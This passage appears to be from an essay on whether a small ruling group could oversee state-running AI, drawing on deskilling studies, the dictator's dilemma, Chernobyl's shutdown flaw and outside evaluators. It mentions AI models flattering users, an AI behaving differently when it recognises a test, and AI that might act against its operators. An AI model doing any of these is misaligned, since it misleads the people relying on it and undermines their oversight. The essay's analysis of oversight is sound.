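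Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of cases in which people already know the right answer, to measure how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. A ruling group could do this with the same planted faults it would use to test its engineers, and count how many both reviewers missed. It would still need people to investigate whenever only one reviewer raised an alarm.

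## What the remaining people would still understand

The people who investigate a disputed alarm need to understand the AI well enough to do four things without its help: predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, explain why it failed, notice when its reports are false, and stop or repair it.

People can have authority over an AI system without understanding it. A minister who can order a shutdown may not know what the shutdown would do. Reading a summary every morning tells the minister only what its author, probably another AI, included. A better test of understanding would be to take away the staff's AI assistants for a day and ask the staff why an agent did something odd the week before.

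Even the developers of today's largest models can't fully explain why those models behave as they do. A ruling group would therefore start with limited understanding, as a free country would, and might then lose some of it. Its staff could get out of practice or stop telling the group what they know.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared procedures the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. *Augmentation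 or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cautions that the study was not randomised, so different patients or the time of year might explain some of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Some of them did very few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

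The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI. A ruling group's engineers would be more like the Polish doctors, since they would use AI every day. The ruler could make them work without it for a few weeks a year, but he would lose those weeks of their work, and he already has too few engineers.

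The endoscopists in both studies had learned to find growths without AI. The young loyalists a ruling group hoped to train would learn while AI did most of the work. This might not harm them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later procedures, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

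Programmers are closer to the people a ruling group would need to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a code library none of them had used. More than half had programmed for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts, skills that Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI's work.

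According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The result deserves some extra weight because Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding AI and had little reason to hope for it.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. People who let the assistant write the code or fix the errors averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on the pattern. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%. But each pattern covers just a few people, and the more curious ones may have chosen the habits that went with higher scores. The researchers had also told everyone to finish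 as fast as they could, and a ruling group in a hurry to replace the experts it had driven out would probably do the same.

Other experiments have mostly found that people do worse on their own after using AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students again two days after a programming session. Of those who had used AI, 41% couldn't recall a single line of code, compared with 4% of the others. The gap in what they remembered was just as large at the end of the session, so the AI users seem to have learned less in the first place. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people did 11 fraction problems, and about half of the people had GPT-5 to help. Everyone then did three more problems without it. The people who had used AI did worse and were less persistent. Losing persistence could be serious for a checker,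 who sometimes has to spend weeks on a small oddity.

Some studies find no effect on learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial of 452 programming students in Munich, some of whom used ChatGPT or an AI tutor during a 90-minute exercise. The students who used AI did better on the exercise and learned about as much as the others, as measured by a supervised test without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a school experiment in which unrestricted AI harmed pupils' later maths performance, while a tutor designed to guide them mostly avoided this harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

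The best people may be able to use AI without losing much skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavier AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached the most prestigious student contests. One explanation is that the strongest programmers use AI alongside their own practice, and that contests which forbid AI screen out people who use it as a substitute. If so, a ruler who hired the most skilled checkers and regularly tested them without AI might keep most of their skill. Choosing checkers mainly for loyalty would bring in more people whose skills suffer from using AI.

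### What frightened people report

Skilled engineers are not much use to a ruler if they tell him only what he wants to hear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler avoid displeasing him, so the more they fear him, the less he knows about what they really think and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music after the Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize.

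In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd his own party had assembled, and looked shocked when people jeered. He was executed four days later. His secret police had informers throughout the country, yet he still seems not to have known how unpopular he was.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's idea into a model. A popular ruler always hears public support, and an unpopular one hears it with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If *p* is the chance that he is popular before he hears anything, the chance after he hears support is

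*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The same formula can describe reports about AI, although Gehlbach and colleagues didn't apply it that way. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler's AI is loyal, and *q* the chance that his engineers report that all is well when it isn't. Suppose he is 80% sure of the AI at first. If his engineers would hide a problem 10% of the time, a report that all is well makes him 98% sure. If they would hide it 90% of the time, the same report barely raises his confidence, to 82%.

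Gehlbach and colleagues show that some rulers escape the dilemma. In a mild regime, support is mostly genuine, so the ruler can believe it. In a very harsh one, he ignores apparent support and mobilises his security forces anyway, which takes little extra effort because he already has them. A ruler who doubts his AI has no precaution that gets easier in this way. He could switch the AI off whenever he was unsure, but he would lose more by doing so as the AI took over more of the state.

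In their model, partly rigged elections also help the ruler, largely because winning persuades his opponents that he is popular, so they leave him alone. An AI planning to act against him wouldn't need to care how popular he was.

The problem can get worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He then values loyalty more and competence less, and makes worse decisions. Even calculating rulers can end up in an "informational bubble".

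Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that a ruler who relies on AI to read everyone's messages and tell him the truth could end up deeper in his bubble. A system that learns from what frightened people write, and from what censors let them publish, will tend to repeat the regime's own beliefs. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their warning that AI can weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". *Spirals of Delusion* also points out that democracies use biased systems too, but people harmed by the bias can protest and sometimes get it corrected. In an autocracy, the people at the top may never find out about it.

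The essay came out before ChatGPT, and the argument seems weaker for models that have learned from text from all over the world. A ruling group that took over such a model would start with one trained on a good deal of text its censors would have cut. But the group would probably retrain the model to be loyal, and the model's daily information would come from officials who feared for their jobs. AI that checks other AI is especially vulnerable to fearful reporting. If engineers mark every odd incident as harmless because an alarm would get them into trouble, and the group trains its AI reviewers on those records, the reviewers will learn to ignore such incidents too.

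### Flattery from the AI itself

AI models also flatter people who haven't threatened anyone. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more.

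This makes flattery hard for the person receiving it to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that public mockery led the company to withdraw it within days. Tests before the release had mostly looked good, and users in small trials had seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A ruler's private AI adviser would have only a handful of users, and the most important of them would be the person it was flattering.

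Flattery can also build on itself. CyberPeace, drawing on research by Chandra and colleagues, describes a user who tells a chatbot about a half-formed fear, gets agreement, and comes back more convinced. A ruler who already suspected his engineers of disloyalty could easily talk himself into a purge this way, even if the AI had no plan of its own.

But developers can measure and reduce flattery. It was one of the ten faults that Anthropic's AI agents reduced in small models, so a ruler who asked for a franker adviser could probably get one. Someone would still have to retrain it to contradict him, and defend the change when he disliked its answers.

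### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency button to shut their reactor down, and its power rose so fast that it destroyed the reactor. The rods meant to stop the chain reaction had long pieces of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up for the first few seconds.

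The operators had pulled out far more rods than the rules allowed. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of seven rods left in the core, the emergency system would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds, while with 30 it would have strongly slowed the reaction.

IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how Soviet engineers had found this flaw in 1983. They noticed it while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and, according to a Soviet commission, while starting up the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. The chief designer wrote to the other plants that he would change the design, but he didn't. He also recommended limits on how many rods operators could pull all the way out, but nobody put them into the operating rules. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would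 never arise.

So all the operators had been given about the flaw was a rule, and they misunderstood its purpose. They knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but thought this was to keep the power evenly spread. The instrument that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The plant's former deputy chief engineer wrote in NEI Magazine that the reactor's documents never mentioned that the shutdown system could do the opposite of its job. He had his own conduct to defend, but the IAEA advisers also found that the operators didn't know about several of the reactor's dangers. The advisers still blamed them for some very bad decisions, such as changing the test procedure on the spot.

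Secrecy may have played a part, but the advisers mostly describe warnings that nobody followed up. The nuclear regulator was three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and sold the electricity, so nobody independent could insist on an answer. The advisers think independent reviewers would surely have found the design flaws. But insiders had already found one, so a reviewer with the power to stop the reactor would have been more useful than one who could only detect the problem.

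Concealment is easier to see after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put nearly all the blame on the operators and did not mention the rods. The agency's advisers found the explanation plausible and published it. Analysts abroad then had trouble reproducing the speed of the surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for a missing cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest the rods publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw in 1987.

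Chernobyl's operators had the authority to press the emergency shutdown button and knew how to press it, but they could not predict what it would do. Similarly, a ruling group's staff might have an off-switch for the AI that runs the police, the power grid and the payment system, but nobody would have tested it while the country depended on all three.

### What outside evaluators add

Something similar but much less dramatic happens with AI. In 2025, by OpenAI's account, the American government's AI institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI at first thought its other protections made the flaws harmless, but the institute's staff showed otherwise with a demonstration that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's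 safeguards against biological misuse, and these reports also led to fixes.

OpenAI's engineers were competent and unafraid, but they expected the protections to hold, probably because they had built them and knew how they were supposed to work together. An outsider doesn't share those expectations and loses nothing by showing that they are wrong. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar advantage when they told OpenAI that the data it had given them was incomplete.

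In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting evaluators work inside the companies. A ruling group could make the same arrangement with foreigners, but it would have to let them leave the country knowing how its AI works.

### Machines that nobody fully understands

A defender of small teams could answer that every large organisation runs systems that no single person understands. Nobody knows every part of an airliner, and doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without agreeing on how they work. Millions of people trust both, so it seems unfair to demand that a dozen loyal engineers understand their AI.

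This is a good answer for routine work. But an airliner differs from an AI model because somebody understands each part of the airliner, even though that knowledge is spread among thousands of people. The anaesthetic is a closer comparison. Doctors rely on a very long record of what the drug does to patients, and that record is reliable because the drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model might act differently if it recognises a test.

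Spreading the knowledge among many people works only if they talk to each other. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew about the flaw in its control rods, and the operators knew what they were doing to the reactor that night, but neither group knew both. A serious accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975 had given some warning, but Chernobyl's staff didn't know its cause.

In 1979, American reactor operators at Three Mile Island also badly misread a plant they only partly understood. The accident killed nobody, but the American industry made far-reaching changes afterward. The IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident. Both countries ran reactors too complicated for any one person to understand, but the Americans were better at learning from a failure. They had a press, a legislature and a public that wouldn't let the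 matter drop.

After Chernobyl, the Soviet government redesigned the reactors' control rods and installed an emergency shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds instead of 18. So a closed government can correct its mistakes after a failure too large to hide, if it survives the failure. A ruling group might well do the same if its AI went wrong in a way that was obvious and limited to one city.

Organisations that depend on complicated machines practise working without them. Pilots, for example, train to land when the automatic systems fail. A ruling group could run one ministry without AI for a week each year to test whether its people could still predict, explain and repair failures. But this would also train officials to govern without the ruler's AI, and he might see them as the greatest threat to his power.
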